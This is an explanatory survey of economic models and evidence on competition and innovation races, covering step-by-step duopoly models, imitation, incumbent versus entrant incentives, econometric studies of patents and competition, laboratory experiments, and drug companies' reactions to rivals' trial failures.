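If α is 0, neither firm does any research, however close they are. As the products become more alike, level firms always gain more from taking a lead. A follower's immediate gain from drawing level grows at first and then disappears, because two firms selling identical products at the same cost compete away all their profit.

Leaders in this model do some research because a longer lead can bring higher profits and the follower can't automatically copy each advance. In the main numerical case, they do less than level firms. Profit rises most steeply around the point where the firms are level, so the first step ahead is worth more than later ones. If each step is very small, a leader and a level firm make about the same effort, but a level industry still advances the best technology twice as fast because two firms are working at the frontier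 instead of one.

When steps are small and the products are not perfect substitutes, a follower's effort grows roughly in proportion to the gap, so a firm three steps behind works about three times as hard as a firm one step behind. In Harris and Vickers's races, by contrast, falling further behind discourages a follower. The first result depends on the assumption that a single success brings a follower level however far behind it is, so a wider gap makes that success more valuable without making it harder.

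When Aghion and colleagues made catching up harder for firms further behind, followers did less research than in the main version of their model. Leaders and level firms did more, because a longer lead was better protected. Firms were level less often, and tougher competition slowed innovation in a wider range of cases.

In the main version, though, tougher competition nearly always speeds up innovation. The exceptions require limited imitation and steps that are, according to the 2001 paper, much too large to fit data on growth and research spending. This raises a doubt about the inverted U in the 2005 model, because that model limits leads to one step, which the 2001 paper treats as an approximation to an industry with very large steps. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one model varies collusion and the other varies how similar the products are. But the prediction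 that tough competition eventually reduces innovation looks more fragile than the prediction that level firms have a strong reason to get ahead.

### Why a little imitation helps and a lot hurts

Imitation reduces the reward for innovating, because a leader's advantage doesn't last when rivals can copy its innovations. But it also brings rivals level with leaders, who then have to innovate again to get back ahead. Aghion and colleagues found that the second effect is usually larger when there is little imitation, and the first is always larger when there is a lot.

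The table uses formulas from the 2005 model to illustrate this trade-off. It keeps π₁ at 1 and Δ at 0.75 and changes only the rate of free copying. It counts advances in the best available technology and leaves out steps by followers.

| Rate of free copying (h) | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a follower | Share of time level | Advances in the best technology per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
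| 0 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 21% | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 32% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 52% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 94% | 0.28 |

When copying is easier, level firms and followers both do less research. Even so, the best technology advances faster as h rises to about 1, because the industry spends more time with two firms at the frontier. Beyond that point, the firms are level most of the time but have little reason to do research, since a new lead would last only a few months.

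The 2001 paper proves that a small amount of imitation always speeds progress when a leader can be at most one step ahead. When longer leads are possible, its simulations show the same pattern, except that any imitation slows progress if competition is close to its toughest and steps are not too large. In every version, research stops as imitation becomes instantaneous, because an innovator can no longer earn more than its rival.

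Gan reaches a milder result for AI labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Research would continue because, in Gan's model, a lab benefits when the technology arrives sooner, even if it gains no lead.

A leader might respond to the threat of imitation by keeping an innovation off the market, so that the follower can't learn from the product. Aghion and colleagues tested a variant of their model in which a follower can catch up only with technology that the leader has put to use. Leaders sometimes shelved their innovations, but never when the latest one was only one step ahead of the follower. The main conclusions about competition and imitation still held.

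### More than two firms

These models have two firms per industry and no newcomers, so tougher competition means a fiercer contest between the same two firms. Adding firms can have a different effect. Gilbert and colleagues extended both models to larger industries, keeping the one-step limit, and found that the two-firm conclusions often no longer held.

With identical products and no help for followers, tougher competition between two firms slowed innovation, but adding rivals to the same market sped it up. An extra firm at the frontier leaves each firm there with a smaller share of the profit, so pulling ahead becomes more attractive. An extra follower also adds another chance that somebody will catch a lone leader, whereas tougher competition between two firms only discourages the one follower.

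The contrast reversed when products were differentiated. Making two firms' products much more alike, by raising α from 0.1 to 0.9, increased innovation about fourfold. Adding firms also increased innovation, but only up to three firms when competition was moderate and five when it was intense. Going from three firms to two reduced innovation by 16% in the moderate case and 20% in the intense one. Losing one firm had a smaller effect in larger industries.

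The results differ because a firm responds to the extra profit from its next success, and that profit depends on how customers divide their spending among leaders and followers. Knowing how many firms are competing, or that several are level, is therefore not enough to predict how hard each will try to get ahead.

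## Does a firm that is ahead press on or ease off?

In the one-step model, a leader has no reason to do research. In most other models, it has a reason to ease off, because it already earns money from its current product, and a reason to press on, because it could lose much of that money if someone else made the discovery. Economists first studied these opposing incentives in the case of a monopolist (the incumbent) facing a single firm that wants to enter its market.

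### The profits a leader already has

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a leader has less incentive to innovate than a follower if the innovation would displace the leader's own profits, a result known as the replacement effect (recounted in Parra 2019, *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*). For example, if a new product worth 120 in today's money would wipe out existing profits worth 100, the leader gains only 20 by inventing it, while an outsider gains all 120.

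The effect fades as the old profits run out. Parra models a leader whose patent expires on a fixed date. Suppose a patent lasts twenty years and brings in 10 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. On the first day, the patent's future profits are worth 86. A patent on the next invention would be worth the same, so, leaving rivals aside, the leader would gain nothing by replacing its patent that day. With two years left, the remaining profits are worth 18, and a new patent would add 68. The leader in Parra's model therefore does more research as the expiry date approaches.

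Patent law can also make followers face the replacement effect. If the outsider's invention infringes the leader's patent and a court makes the outsider pay for the leader's lost profits, the outsider keeps only 20 of its 120. Parra finds that followers do less research than leaders throughout a patent's life if new inventions are likely enough to infringe.

### What a leader would lose to an entrant

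In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered an incumbent whose rival will make the invention if it does not.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 as a monopolist, but it and an entrant would earn 40 each if they shared the market. One of them will patent a substitute product, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get the patent. The incumbent keeps its 100 if it wins and gets 40 if it loses, so it would pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out. The entrant would pay no more than 40 to get in. The incumbent therefore outspends the entrant, even though the new product adds nothing to the incumbent's profits and it may never use the patent.

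This stronger motive is the efficiency effect. It arises whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together. In the example, the monopoly earns 100 and the two competitors earn 80 between them. Competitors usually earn less because they undercut each other. The incumbent in the example would win even if the entrant's research were 40% more productive. Fudenberg and colleagues group Gilbert and Newbery's model with those in which any small advantage shuts a rival out, as in epsilon-preemption.

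Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result holds only if the winner can't sell its patent. If the entrant won, the two firms would together earn 20 more if it sold the patent to the incumbent than if they competed. If they would agree on a price of 50, the entrant gains 50 by winning the race and the incumbent loses 50 by not winning it. Both have the same amount at stake, whatever the price, so the more efficient researcher wins. If that is the entrant, the monopoly still survives because the incumbent buys the patent.

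### When discovery is a matter of luck

In Gilbert and Newbery's contest, an incumbent that spends too little is certain to lose its monopoly. If discovery is uncertain, an incumbent that slows down keeps earning its monopoly profit until some firm succeeds. Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, studied this case and reversed Gilbert and Newbery's result for drastic innovations, which are so much better than the old product that it no longer limits the price the new product's owner can charge.

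Lee and Wilde's race, with Vickers's cost function, illustrates this. The interest rate is 10%, so an incumbent whose monopoly is worth 100 earns 10 a year while the race lasts. A firm running at hazard rate x pays 50x² a year, or twice that in the middle row.

| What happens if the entrant wins | Yearly cost of research | Incumbent's hazard rate | Entrant's hazard rate | Incumbent's chance of winning |
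|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms share the market and have 40 each | 50x² | 0.32 | 0.30 | 52% |
| The firms share the market and have 40 each | 100x² | 0.14 | 0.15 | 48% |
| The entrant has 120 and the incumbent nothing | 50x² | 0.77 | 0.82 | 48% |

In the last row, the incumbent would also have 120 if it won. In the first, an incumbent that was sure to win the bidding contest is now barely the favourite, and doubling the cost of research is enough to make it the underdog. Solving the model gives an exact condition for the incumbent to work harder than the entrant:

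y(M − L − E) > m − r(M − E)

Here M is the incumbent's payoff if it wins, L is its payoff if it loses, and E is the entrant's payoff if the entrant wins. The entrant's hazard rate is y, the interest rate is r, and m is the incumbent's yearly profit during the race. The left side is the efficiency effect, which is the amount the two firms would lose by sharing the market, times y, the rate at which the entrant threatens to cause that loss. The right side is the replacement effect, which is m minus any extra profit the innovation would earn each year if the incumbent owned it rather than the entrant.

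If the firms would share the market, the condition becomes 20y > 4, so the incumbent works harder than the entrant only if the entrant's hazard rate is above 0.2. With a drastic innovation, M equals E and L is zero, so the left side is zero whatever the entrant's hazard rate. Either firm would win the same monopoly, but the incumbent works less hard for it because it already has one.

### When a lead tends to grow

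These contests end with one invention. In a race without an end, a firm that gains a step must decide again whether to press on or ease off. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms in such a race tends to widen or narrow according to which raises their joint payoff, meaning their combined profits minus their combined research costs.

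The reasoning extends the efficiency effect. If a slightly wider gap raises the two firms' joint payoff, the leader gains more than the follower loses, so the leader will work harder to widen the gap than the follower will to stop it from widening. The incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model outbids its rival for the same reason.

Research costs can produce this pattern even if profits don't. Suppose two firms earn a total of 100 a year at any gap, but spend 15 each on research when they are level and 2 each when they are far apart. Their joint payoff is 70 when level and 96 when far apart. The leader has a reason to pull away simply because both firms can spend less on research once the rival is far behind.

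After a lead grows or shrinks, the leader works harder than the follower if the firms' joint payoff would rise as the gap widened from there, and the follower works harder if it would fall. But Budd and colleagues also found, by simulation, that expectations can break this pattern. How firms expect the gap to move affects how much they spend, which in turn affects how the gap moves. In some equilibria, this feedback makes the follower work harder even though every other force favours the leader.

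### Fighting for a lead that lasts

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, give an example in which a leader invests heavily to gain a step that adds nothing to its yearly profit. Two firms can be level, one step apart or two steps apart. Level firms earn 0.5 a year each. A leader earns 1 a year whether it is one or two steps ahead, and a follower earns nothing. A firm pays x²/2 a year to advance at hazard rate x. The follower has to draw level before it can lead, and a two-step lead is permanent.

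The table solves their equations for three interest rates. Each figure is a hazard rate per year.

| Interest rate | Leader, one step ahead | Each level firm | Follower, one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 3.75 | 3.79 | 1.96 |
| 2% | 19.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |

A permanent lead is worth 2 at an interest rate of 50% and 50 at a rate of 2%, so both firms work harder when the rate is low. The leader's effort rises much more than the follower's. Both firms know they will compete hard if they are level, so the follower gains little by catching up and the leader has a strong reason to prevent it. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two firms' efforts grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero, although in the table the ratio settles at about two to one.

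At a rate of 10%, a leader that loses its one-step lead hardly changes its effort, while the firm that caught up almost doubles its own. If the leader instead gains a second step, the race is over and it stops. Until then it spends about seven times its yearly profit on research, so it needs investors willing to wait for the monopoly.

No real lead is guaranteed to last. In Liu and colleagues' full model, the gap can grow without limit, but the follower occasionally gains a step for free as knowledge spreads. The follower still gives up once it is far enough behind. The leader keeps going beyond that point to build what they call a buffer, because falling back into the contested region would be expensive. The leader stops too when enlarging the buffer is no longer worth the cost.

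Suppose that a firm doing research advances one step a year on average and that the follower also gets a free step every ten years on average. The follower stops research when it is three steps behind, and the leader stops when it is six ahead. At a gap of two, both firms are doing research, so the lead grows at a rate of 1 step a year and shrinks at a rate of 1.1. At a gap of three, the lead still grows at 1 but shrinks at only 0.1, so it usually reaches six. Neither firm then does research until the follower's next free step, after ten years on average, prompts the leader to resume. Losing a step therefore restarts a leader that has stopped, but does not change the effort of a leader whose follower is still doing research, since that leader is already working at full capacity.

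The leader never gives up at a smaller gap than the follower does. If it did, the follower would keep catching up while the leader did nothing, so a large lead would not last and would be worth little. The follower would then have little reason to try to take the lead itself.

Liu and colleagues designed the model to explain why markets became more concentrated and productivity growth slowed as interest rates fell. Other economists put more weight on a slower spread of technology from leaders to followers, and both explanations could be right.

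### Why the security of a long lead matters to a short one

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, study how strongly the law should protect a leader, depending on the size of its lead. In their model, as in many racing models, a large gap discourages research by both firms, so a leader tends to ease off as its lead grows and work harder as it shrinks. This would seem to imply that the law should let followers copy leaders that are far ahead, as Aghion and colleagues suggested in 2001.

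Acemoglu and Akcigit reach the opposite conclusion, because a firm one step ahead is also working for the chance to be further ahead. They call this the trickle-down of incentives. Liu and colleagues' three-position example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the law changes so that a two-step lead lasts ten years on average before the follower copies everything and draws level. Effort falls from 3.75 to 1.75 for a leader one step ahead, from 3.79 to 1.92 for a level firm, and from 1.96 to 1.08 for a follower, even though the law hasn't changed for firms that are level or one step apart.

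In Acemoglu and Akcigit's simulated economy, the best policy protects large leads more than small ones and raises yearly growth from 1.86% to 2.04%. Weakening protection equally for all leads lowers growth. How a leader responds to a change in the gap therefore depends on where the secure positions are. A leader that has just moved closer to one has a reason to speed up, even if it would ease off after reaching it.

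Hörner finds a similar pattern in a race that never ends. Firms invest when they are far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and when they are behind and at risk of staying behind. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A leader may therefore speed up after its lead grows and slow down after it shrinks, whereas a monopolist resting on its lead would do the opposite.

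It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) point out that small changes in the parameters of an endless race decide whether the competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched. Participants in their laboratory experiment reacted far less to such changes. One player usually became entrenched, but investment was highest when the rivals were close.

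### What makes a leader sprint or coast

Whether a leader presses on or eases off depends a lot on whether a follower can leapfrog it. Liu and colleagues' argument requires followers to catch up gradually, because a longer lead wouldn't protect a leader that followers could leapfrog. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, consider gradual catching up less realistic than a leap that becomes more expensive as the gap widens. They cite James Watt's 1769 patent on a separate condenser for steam engines. Several engineers improved on Watt's engine, but according to Piazza and Zheng, none could sell their engines until the patent had expired, because every better engine still needed the condenser.

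In one model, a follower one step behind can overtake the leader with a single success, while a follower two steps behind does no research because it is too expensive. A leader one step ahead may race to get two ahead, after which both firms stop doing research. If the gap later shrinks to one step, the leader starts again. US company data show a similar decline in research among firms that have a market share above 50% or have led for at least ten years. For some parameter values, however, the industry in the model has another equilibrium in which leaders do no research and only followers innovate, so the technology and the profits don't always determine what a leader will do.

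*Two Ways to the Top* models a race in which firms far behind the leader can try a risky alternative method that, with a single success, takes them past the leader. When this method becomes cheaper, firms that are far behind work harder, but firms that are close together work less, because falling behind hurts them less and pulling far ahead makes them less safe than before.

Accumulated know-how also lets a leader ease off. *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008) adds Doraszelski's stock of knowledge to a model of a step-by-step race. Without that stock, the leader's effort rises as its lead grows, because distance protects it from future competition, and falls if the lead shrinks. When the stock is included, past research keeps producing successes, so the leader does less as its lead grows and more if a rival starts to catch up.

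A leader is most likely to press on if a rival is close behind, if it would lose heavily by sharing the market, and if another step or two would make its lead hard to reverse. It also has to be patient, or have patient investors, because much of the reward comes later. A leader is more likely to ease off if its current product will stay profitable for years and the next one would merely replace it, if its rivals have already given up, or if rivals could copy its advances or leap past them.

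## Do level firms really invest more when competition is tougher?

In laboratory experiments, level players do invest more when competition is tougher. The evidence from real industries is weaker, partly because economists can rarely observe which firms are level. Causation can also run from innovation to competition, because a successful innovator may gain market power and make its industry look uncompetitive.

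### Patents and profit margins in Britain

Aghion and colleagues fitted their 2005 model to data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They included every firm whose name began with A to L, plus all the large research spenders, and dropped those with missing data or big mergers. The firms belonged to 17 broad industries. Each observation covered one industry in one year, and excluding years in which an industry had too few firms left 354 observations.

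The study measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. It measured competition using the Lerner index, which is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a share of the price. Company accounts don't report that cost, so the study approximated the index as operating profit minus the cost of capital, divided by sales. A firm with sales of £100 million, an operating profit of £12 million and a capital cost of £7 million has an index of 0.05. The competition measure is one minus the industry's average index, so it equals 1 when firms make no profit beyond the cost of their capital. Market shares would have been a poor alternative because many of the firms sold abroad.

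Patenting rose with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, which was also the median, and then fell. The published coefficients imply that an industry at 0.90 has 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry at 1 has 44% fewer. Few industries were that far from the peak. Hashmi (2011), a working paper that re-examined the study, gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for competition in the British data. A 0.02 move from the peak lowers patenting by only about 8%.

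To separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that reached different industries at different times: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market Programme and interventions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. Telecoms, for example, had such changes in 1981, 1984 and 1989, and textiles in 1989. Governments had little obvious reason to base the timing on how much an industry patented. The curve hardly moved when the analysis used these policy changes. But the analysis also used American and French data on the same industries, such as their productivity, and a new technology could affect both those figures and British patents.

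The inverted U also appeared in five-year averages, which allow for delays in competition's effect on patents. The shape was similar when research spending was used instead of patents, but it was not statistically significant. That sample was much smaller because British firms didn't have to report research spending before 1990.

### Did level industries respond more?

An inverted U alone doesn't show that level firms cause the rising side, so Aghion and colleagues measured how far each firm's productivity fell short of the most productive firm's in its industry. They averaged these shortfalls to get the industry's technology gap.

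As their model predicts, the gap widened when competition became tougher, but only slightly. When competition in an industry rose by 0.02, its gap widened by about 0.02, compared with an average gap of 0.49.

The model also predicts a steeper curve in more level industries. When Aghion and colleagues fitted a separate curve to industries with below-median gaps, it was steeper than the curve for all industries, and patenting was higher at every level of competition.

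The regression reported alongside the separate curve is much less convincing. Its two terms that let the curve vary with the gap are jointly statistically significant, but neither is significant alone. They imply that, at a competition level of 0.90, patenting rises only about 5% more steeply in an industry whose gap is one standard deviation below average than in one whose gap is one standard deviation above. They also imply that the more level industry has 5% to 10% fewer patents when competition is between 0.90 and 0.95, which contradicts the separate curve.

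An industry's average gap is a rough guide to which firms are level. An industry with one outstanding firm and ten identical followers has a large average gap, even though the followers are level with each other.

### Does one curve fit every industry?

The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data twenty years later in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He explains that the original study used a method designed for counts, which can understate uncertainty when the data vary a lot. The study also fitted a quadratic curve, which will eventually bend downwards even if the benefits of competition only level off.

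Gelman replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that the second line could rise, stay flat or fall. He still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99% that patenting first rises and then falls as competition increases. But this assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. In a longer account, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he writes that separate curves for each industry would not show the pattern, and that the data are too sparse to estimate such curves properly. Aghion and colleagues had reported "part or all" of an inverted U in each of the four most innovative industries, but this is a weak test because even a line that only rises counts as part of an inverted U.

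The data include few observations at high levels of competition, so the falling side of the curve depends on how a couple of industries' patents were counted. Gelman also doubts that changes in patenting track changes in innovation. Electric and gas companies in the sample had no patents for several years and then suddenly had many.

*An inverted-U relationship using Japanese industry data*, a replication with data from 1964 to 2006, had the same problem. It found the inverted U when it fitted one curve to all industries and decades, but the result became fragile when it let the slopes differ.

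### Why do the American results conflict?

Hashmi repeated the British analysis on a much larger American data set and reached opposite conclusions in two versions of the work. The 2011 working paper found that innovation increased with competition, but the published article, *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), found that it decreased mildly. In both versions, Hashmi looked for changes in competition that came from abroad, but the first used several measures of foreign competition and the second used exchange rates, which may partly explain the reversal.

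Each version adapted the step-by-step model to explain why America differed from Britain. The 2011 working paper assumed that American industries were more level, which made the escape-competition effect stronger there, while the 2013 article assumed that British industries were more level. The 2013 article found support for its assumption in the data, but the working paper called its own support "not strong" and gave both countries the same average gap of 0.49. Because the model can explain either result, depending on which country is assumed to be more level, explaining one of them adds little support for it.

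The two countries' data also differ a great deal, as the working paper's figures show.

| | British data | American data |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 311 | 7,789 |
| Industries | 17 | 116 |
| Observations (one industry in one year) | 354 | 2,756 |
| Average competition | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation of competition | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Average citation-weighted patents | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The British observations run from about 0.85 to 1, so the average American industry falls below the range that produced the British curve. If that curve continued to the left, most American industries would be on its rising side, and tougher competition would increase innovation. The working paper found this increase, but the published article did not. It seems unlikely that American markets were so much less competitive than British ones, and some of the difference may come from how the profit margins were calculated.

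### Level players and followers in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set who is level and how tough competition is. For *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues recruited 86 people in Zurich, mostly students, to play a two-person version of the step-by-step game. A leader earned 200 points a round and a follower earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each without competition and nothing with full competition.

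Only one player could invest in each round, paying for a chance to move up a step. A 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. Leaders could not invest, and followers also had a free 30% chance of drawing level. The long version of the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and the short version had an 80% chance.

The analysis covers only first-round choices, because later positions depended on earlier play. Each person chose an investment for each starting position, and a computer picked one at random. The table shows the average chance of success that players bought, calculated from the reported differences. For comparison, the last two columns show the game's solution for players who care only about their expected points and expect their rivals to do the same.

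| Position and length of game | Players' choice, no competition | Players' choice, full competition | Best choice, no competition | Best choice, full competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, long | 28% | 38% | 17% | 35% |
| Level, short | 21% | 27% | 10% | 19% |
| Follower, long | 30% | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Follower, short | 26% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

Full competition raised level players' investment by 35% in the long game and 28% in the short one. Followers cut theirs by 20% and 42%, respectively. All four changes were statistically significant. Followers cut investment less in the long game, as the theory predicts, because drawing level gave them time to take the lead. Level players also responded more strongly in the long game, as predicted, but that difference could easily have been chance.

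The escape-competition effect is real in this setting, but it is weaker than the theory implies. Full competition should have roughly doubled a level player's investment but raised it by only about a third, even though the change in competition was as large as the model allows. Players also invested more than was profitable in every condition. In the short game with full competition, followers had almost nothing to gain from catching up, yet they paid for a 15% chance of it, perhaps because they disliked being behind.

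In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds, taking turns to invest. All pairs started level, and a leader could now get more than one step ahead. The leading player's final technology level averaged 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. With more competition, pairs spent less time level, as the model predicts, but total innovation never fell. This doesn't contradict the 2005 model, in which more competition doesn't reduce innovation if followers can copy easily. Copying was easy here, because followers had a free 30% chance of it each round.

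In the 50-round game, followers' motives also seemed to change over time. Early on, players one step behind invested most under full competition, apparently because they hoped to take the lead later. Near the end, they invested most under no competition. This evidence is less reliable than the first-round choices because players had fallen behind partly through their own decisions.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments that changed competition in other ways. Isaac and Reynolds found in 1988 that adding contestants to a one-period patent race lowered each person's investment but raised the total. Sacco and Schmutzler (2011) made rivals' products more alike and found that investment was lowest at intermediate levels of competition, a U rather than an inverted U. Making the market tougher for two level rivals is evidently a different treatment from adding a third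 competitor.

The patent-race experiments by Zizzo (2002) and by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo did not vary how tough competition was, so they can't directly test the escape-competition effect. But players in the second experiment invested most when they were close together in the race, which fits the idea that level firms try hardest.

### What happened when Chinese competitors arrived?

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and manufacturers in Europe and America soon faced many more Chinese rivals. The timing had little to do with those manufacturers' own research, so economists have used China's entry as a natural test of whether competition spurs innovation.

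Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. They looked closely at textiles and clothing, where the removal of quotas exposed some products to Chinese imports more than others. Surviving firms that faced more Chinese competition filed more patents, did more research and became more productive. Firms with few patents or low productivity tended to shrink or close. They estimate that Chinese competition accounted for about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

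The patent result is in doubt. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found several coding errors in an important check on it. In *Trade Induced Technological Change* (2020), they noted that patents per firm fell by 94% both among the firms most exposed to China and among firms that were not exposed. A summary of the critique in FREE Policy Briefs concludes that a significant increase in European innovation is unlikely, but calls for more research.

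Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about level firms. Bloom and colleagues point out that European firms had a large technological lead over Chinese ones at the time. Imports from other developed countries, whose makers were presumably closer to level with European firms, had no significant effect on innovation. If firms were innovating to escape level rivals, those imports should have mattered most. Bloom and colleagues discuss another explanation, in which Chinese competition makes old products less profitable and so frees staff and equipment for work on new ones. That could happen whether or not the rivals are level.

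American studies also disagree with each other. In 2020 Autor and co-authors found that US firms produced fewer patents in industries where Chinese imports rose more. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* (2025) reproduces this result for whole industries but finds the opposite between firms within an industry. It uses software to compare the product descriptions in the annual reports of American electronics and electrical appliance makers with the product descriptions of Chinese firms that first exported to the United States between 2001 and 2003. Over the next five years, the American firms with the most similar products increased their citation-weighted patents relative to the others, patented more new products and moved into new lines of business.

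Both findings can be true. If Chinese imports reduced innovation across the industry, firms in direct competition might just have cut back less than the rest. A comparison within the industry can't distinguish a smaller cut from an increase. The comparison does suggest that industry averages, which nearly all the tests in this section use, hide how much pressure individual firms are under.

A firm can also escape a rival without advancing the technology. *Quantity vs. Value* (Lie and Yang, 2025) found that US manufacturers facing Chinese competition filed more patents, but those patents were less valuable and less technologically important. The firms moved from major inventions to small improvements that set their products apart. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in citation-weighted patents among electronics firms, although Lie and Yang studied manufacturing as a whole. The step-by-step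 model can't represent this shift because it assumes every innovation moves a firm forward by the same amount.

### Do firms near the frontier respond differently?

The studies agree more on which firms suffer. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* cites papers, including one by Aghion and others (2024), that find the most productive firms innovate more when import competition increases. Weaker firms are often discouraged from innovating, as Cusolito, Garcia-Marin and Maloney (2023) found in Chile. American firms that had already invested more in research also lost less to Chinese imports, because they could more easily differentiate their products.

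This split resembles the one between level players and followers in Zurich, but it is stronger evidence for the Schumpeterian effect on followers than for the escape-competition effect. A firm near the frontier of its own industry may be far ahead of the foreign firm that has just entered its market, so its extra research may not be an attempt to get ahead of an equal. It may also have more money and better researchers, which would help it respond to almost any threat.

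## What have firms done when a particular rival innovated?

Economists who have followed particular firms and their rivals, mostly in drugs and computer hardware, find that a rival's success or failure often changes which projects a firm pursues. There is much less evidence that it changes how much the firm spends on research overall.

### Why firms can move together without racing

Suppose two drug companies double their spending on the same kind of drug in the same year. One may be reacting to the other, or both may have read about the same university discovery. Spending figures alone aren't enough to determine which.

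Two firms can seem to be reacting strongly to each other when both are reacting to the same news. Suppose each firm's spending changes partly because of scientific news that reaches both firms and partly for reasons unrelated to the other firm. If the two causes account for equal shares of the variation, the firms' spending changes have a correlation of 0.5, even though neither firm is responding to the other.

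One remedy is to measure the opportunity itself and check whether any correlation is left. Another is to study a dated event, such as a failed drug trial, that happens to one firm and not to its rivals. A third is to look for something that changes only some firms' costs. Krieger (2021) notes in *Trials and Terminations* that Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen did this in 2013 with US state tax credits for research. A credit makes research cheaper for the firms that receive it without making the science more promising for everyone.

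### Did drug companies race?

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether drug companies race each other for the same molecule, as economics textbooks often describe. It used confidential records, covering more than 17 years, from five American and five European companies that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records showed spending on each research programme, such as the one for ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure. Company totals would have combined dozens of separate contests.

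If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a programme when its rivals did. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation, which disappeared once they accounted for technological opportunity. Cockburn describes one of their measures in *Risk and Return* (1999), from Britain's Office of Health Economics. They identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated each as news that might set off a race. They also found no correlation between companies in either changes in spending or spending that past patterns would not have predicted.

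A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. Companies rarely start or stop programmes, and they tend to keep funding steady for three to five years. Sales of related drugs had a small effect.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies tended to do better when their rivals did, rather than having less left to discover. A company whose rivals won important patents at a rate per dollar 10% above average won about 2% more of them itself. The researchers interpret this as knowledge spreading between companies. The same pattern would appear if the field became easier for everyone. They tried to control for this with a list of highly cited papers, but the list probably doesn't capture the whole effect.

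The companies may have watched each other closely even though their spending was only weakly correlated. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, the firms' spending moves in opposite directions when one pulls ahead and in the same direction when the other catches up, so the average correlation over both moments could be close to zero. Cockburn adds that some followers may have given up, which would also weaken the correlation. Cockburn and Henderson conclude only that the most extreme predictions, in which racing uses up most of the profit from research, probably describe the industry badly.

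Drug discovery also offers many prizes. Squibb patented the ACE inhibitor captopril in 1977, and at least eleven other ACE inhibitors in tablet form followed. In Reinganum's model, a generous reward for imitators slows every firm down, so racing theory would roughly predict a weak reaction to rivals here. The study covers the search for promising drugs, and companies may compete differently once they start testing them on patients.

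### What happens when a rival's drug fails?

Krieger studied that later stage using data on 10,637 projects (each one drug aimed at one disease) that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He measured how often companies ended their own projects in the six months after a rival abandoned one, and compared that with the rate for projects of the same age and for the same disease whose companies had not recently had such news.

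A rival's failure should encourage a company, because it would have fewer competitors if its own drug succeeded. But the failure may also be a sign of problems with the technology. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated these two effects by distinguishing companies that sell in the same markets from companies that work on similar technologies. Krieger later applied the same distinction to individual drugs.

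| Rival drug that failed | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | About −5%, not statistically significant |

When the rival's drug used the same technology, the warning from its failure outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. For example, suppose two firms are testing drugs that rely on the same biological mechanism, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each drug has a 60% chance of success. If not, both fail. A successful drug earns 100 if it is alone on the market and 60 if the rival's drug also succeeds.

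Before any news, a firm has a 30% chance of success and expects to earn 22.8. If a rival's drug that relies on a related mechanism fails, the firm would have the market to itself, but its chance of success drops to 17% and its expected earnings fall to 17.1. The firm should then stop if finishing its trial would cost another 20. If the rival's drug had the same odds but relied on an unrelated mechanism, its failure would raise the firm's expected earnings from 26.4 to 30.

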